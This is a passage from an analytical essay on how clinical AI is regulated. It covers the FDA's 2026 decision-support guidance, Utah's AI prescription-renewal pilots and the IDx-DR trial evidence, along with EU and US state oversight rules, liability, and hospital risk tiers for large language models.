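The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions on January 6, 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it offered a single answer instead of a list. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions.

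Software that recommends a specific antibiotic to a clinician, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics, can therefore go on sale without FDA review. Software that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm is still regulated as a device, because it gives a specific output for a time-critical decision. The antibiotic software is also legally a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the review requirement and could reverse that decision.

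The single-answer policy shouldn't apply to software that picks one antidepressant, since several are usually defensible. But the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and a model's output can make one drug look like the only sensible choice.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA didn't ask for public comment first. They also ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, particularly for software that gives clinicians unvalidated risk scores or likely diagnoses.

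Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect many generative AI tools to reach clinics without the FDA sign-off they probably would have needed before. They argue that explaining an output isn't enough, because mistakes often happen when one party hands a patient over to another. Researchers would need to test how much a chatbot should tell the clinician, and when, because a long list of possible diagnoses could obscure the important one or lead to needless tests.

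Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that the old guidance also had critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, who thought it imposed conditions that weren't in the statute. They may have been right, but Congress wrote the statute before LLMs could produce a persuasive case for almost any recommendation.

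The FDA withdrew a document on the clinical evaluation of software devices a day after loosening its decision-support guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). A corrected version of that guidance, issued on January 29, still lists a document with the same title as the withdrawn one among the agency's existing policies.

### The FDA's stance on Utah

The FDA says that software giving recommendations to patients is a device. Doctronic's AI deals directly with patients, and once physicians stop approving its renewals, no clinician will see a recommendation before it takes effect. On a plain reading, the exemption for decision support can't cover this use.

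Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission, according to the Associated Press story *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

In January, the FDA declined to comment on the pilot and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which cites Politico. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, said the agency might defer to the states, as it has on medical marijuana, or might later decide that the technology needs authorization. In July, Perrone still described the FDA's approach as hands-off. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told him that Utah should have demanded data on prescription refills before the launch.

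In August, however, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It discusses rating devices by their autonomy and by the harm a wrong output could do. The autonomy scale could run from informational outputs, such as a risk score, to fully autonomous actions, such as prescribing medication, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The prescribing example is hard to reconcile with the January view that prescribing by AI was outside the agency's purview.

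National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. The paper suggests assessing a device's competence somewhat as medical schools assess physicians, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. It also asks whether telling people to talk to their doctor makes a patient-facing product any less directive.

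More controversially, the FDA is considering whether to accept greater uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That could work for frequent errors that are easy to notice, but it would work badly for rare ones, because a monthly 10% sample can miss a dangerous error for a year. Patients, providers and companies have submitted hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026), and the official in charge has said the aim is formal guidance (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

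### A system that earned its autonomy

The FDA has let AI make a diagnosis without requiring a clinician to interpret the images. In April 2018, it authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A staff member in a primary care office photographs both eyes, and the software, which isn't an LLM, either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

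In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Before the trial, they set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. An independent reading center determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images. Of the 819 patients they could fully analyze, 198 had disease that needed a referral. Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7%).

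The company paid for the trial, and the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target. The system also missed about one in eight patients who needed a referral. But the disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next screening to catch some of them, and many people with diabetes don't get regular eye exams.

The evidence for AI renewals in Utah is quite different:

| | IDx-DR | Doctronic, first phase | Legion Health, first stage |
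|---|---|---|---|
| Target set in advance | 85% sensitivity, 82.5% specificity | None | More than 98% agreement |
| Who judges the AI | Independent reading center with better images | The company's physicians, reviewing the AI's recommendation | Physicians reviewing the AI's decision |
| Problem cases caught | 87% | 75% by the first physician's judgment, about 90% on a more generous count | No published results |

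IDx-DR was right for roughly 90% of patients. If Utah had judged it by agreement alone, IDx-DR would have failed both Legion's threshold and Nolla's 95% threshold. The evidence for IDx-DR is still much stronger than the evidence for Legion or Nolla, because its trial measured how many sick patients it missed, using a standard that didn't depend on its output.

A renewal service could run a similar trial. The first physician judged that about 26% of Doctronic's requests needed more than a simple renewal. At that rate, around 770 requests would include as many problem cases as the IDx-DR trial did. If only 4 in 250 of Legion's patients had a problem that should stop a renewal, Legion would need more than 12,000 requests to include that many.

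### Has the FDA authorized an LLM?

The FDA may have authorized a software device that uses patient-facing LLMs. In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for what it calls the first such device. In the company's example, without an appointment, the system detects that a diabetic patient's blood sugar is drifting, adjusts the insulin dose within limits a physician has approved, and orders a follow-up test.

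Eleven days later, Perrone quoted an FDA spokesperson as saying that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots. Both statements could be true if the FDA doesn't consider UpDoc's product a chatbot, but the company's announcement isn't independent confirmation. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, was also an author on the randomized trial, with only 32 patients, in which a voice-based AI sped up insulin adjustment.

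Even if UpDoc describes the clearance accurately, it wouldn't be a precedent for a general AI doctor. The physician decides in advance how much the dose may change, and blood sugar readings soon show whether a change was wrong, whereas an antidepressant renewal has no comparable measurement.

Mondaq reports that two other generative AI products, which draft chest X-ray reports for a physician to review, received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation in 2026. The designation speeds up development and review but doesn't permit a company to sell the product. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a secondhand account of reporting by STAT, describes an FDA pilot that lets some generative AI devices reach patients before authorization. If that is accurate, a device may be in use even though the FDA hasn't authorized it.

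### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a clinician to approve each decision. Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system.

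Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, how much human oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the article has no equivalent rule for prescriptions. Retrospective review might therefore satisfy Article 14 where a clinician can still reverse the decision in time, though no court appears to have tested this.

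The EU has postponed these duties. They now begin on December 2, 2027, for the uses the Act lists by name, including triage of emergency patients. They begin on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. Device law applies in the meantime.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone treatment plausibly has such an effect. The decision can be lawful if the patient explicitly consents, but the patient can then ask for a human to intervene. This right protects a patient who knows the AI has refused them a drug, but it does little for a patient whose prescription was renewed by mistake, because they have no reason to object.

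### State laws that require a person

Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The AI may approve care, so the law requires human judgment only where an error would deprive the patient of treatment.

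The law specifies who must make the decision, but not how carefully they must review the case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case in a system that let them reject claims in batches. Cigna disputed the account. A reviewer working at that speed could meet a requirement for human sign-off without providing any of the protection it is meant to ensure.

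Another California law, Assembly Bill 3030, requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person. Clinics can drop the label if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, even though such reviews often miss errors.

Illinois goes further on therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) bars therapists from letting AI "make independent therapeutic decisions" or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Companies can't offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

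A service like Therabot, whose staff read its messages only after they were sent, would probably be illegal in Illinois despite its promising trial. The state's ban is easier to defend for unsupervised chatbots, but it also prohibits services whose staff review messages afterwards, even if a larger trial found that such review worked. People in Illinois can still discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy.

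Other states are moving the opposite way. Perrone reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose founder also co-founded the software company Palantir.

Federal policy could also weaken stricter state laws. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to look for state AI rules that conflict with national priorities. States with such rules could face lawsuits or have funding withheld. The order doesn't repeal any state's authority over medical practice.

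### Who is liable

If a physician approves a harmful prescription, the patient can sue the physician for malpractice. If nobody reviewed the prescription, the possible defendants include the company that ran the AI, a clinic that used it, the clinician responsible for supervising it and the pharmacist. The law firm Sheppard Mullin considers the law on this unsettled.

Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. If courts applied that standard, patients could argue that a competent physician would have refused to renew the prescription, without having to find the fault in the software. Insurance makes it more likely that money is available to pay a claim, but it doesn't determine who was at fault.

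Removing the clinician should generally shift responsibility towards the company that makes the AI. In US courts, drug and device makers often defend themselves by showing that they adequately warned the prescribing physician, who was then responsible for applying the warnings to the patient. That defense is much weaker if no physician made the decision. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has argued that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for harm when clinics use it as directed.

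A physician who reviews a renewal afterward, finds it dangerous and doesn't act could be liable for what happens next. If physicians review only a sample of renewals, most patients have no reviewing physician who could be held liable. In the EU, a new directive treats software as a product, so people injured by software sold from December 9, 2026 can claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. They still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm.

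### Sorting uses by risk

Hospitals also make their own rules. *Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice* (Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues, BMJ Health & Care Informatics, 2026) proposes four tiers for these rules. Clinicians would lead the oversight, with support from professional societies, while formal regulation and clinical evidence develop.

| Tier | Examples | Main safeguards |
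|---|---|---|
| Low | Patient education, scheduling, billing questions | Approved prompts; human sign-off before content goes out |
| Moderate | Record summaries, symptom checkers, trial matching, decision support that isn't autonomous | Clinician confirms the output; training on automation bias; audits |
| High | Individual treatment recommendations, telehealth triage support, automated replies to messages about care plans | Clinical validation; continuous monitoring; control of model updates |
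| Critical | Autonomous prescribing or diagnosis, mental health chatbots without clinician oversight | Regulatory approval; safety trials; explicit consent; real-time human override; independent monitoring |

The top tier fits the evidence best. No published trial shows an LLM prescribing safely by itself, and Utah's pilots started without the safety trials that Mohammad and colleagues would require. That standard can be met, since IDx-DR had both a trial and regulatory approval. But the tier is very broad. It covers both an app that prescribes acne cream and one that starts patients on antipsychotics, although the likely harms differ greatly.

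The moderate tier fits symptom checkers less well because its main safeguard is a clinician who confirms the output, and patients may act on a symptom checker's advice before any clinician sees it. ChatGPT Health's advice on the asthma attack shows how dangerous that could be. Symptom checkers should be at least in the high tier, where the proposal already puts telehealth triage.

Confirming a trial-matching tool's selections can't help the eligible patients it rejects, either. In the Boston trial, the software did better than staff alone even though nobody reviewed its rejections. The proposal also puts "data synthesis across patient records" in the critical tier, so a tool that searches a hospital's records for trial candidates could arguably belong to either tier.

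*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, written for intensive care, also considers whether clinicians can reverse a decision, which would help here. It says that the same output may be appropriate in one setting and unacceptable in another, and that its tiers rest on expert judgment because intensive care has no prospective trials of LLMs. Such trials are scarce elsewhere in medicine too. In *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review with its own tiers, 89% of the evidence came from benchmarks or simulations.

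Mohammad and colleagues don't use formal probability scores, which makes their tiers easy to apply. But it also means a hospital can't use the tiers to determine how low the error rate must be before it relaxes review.
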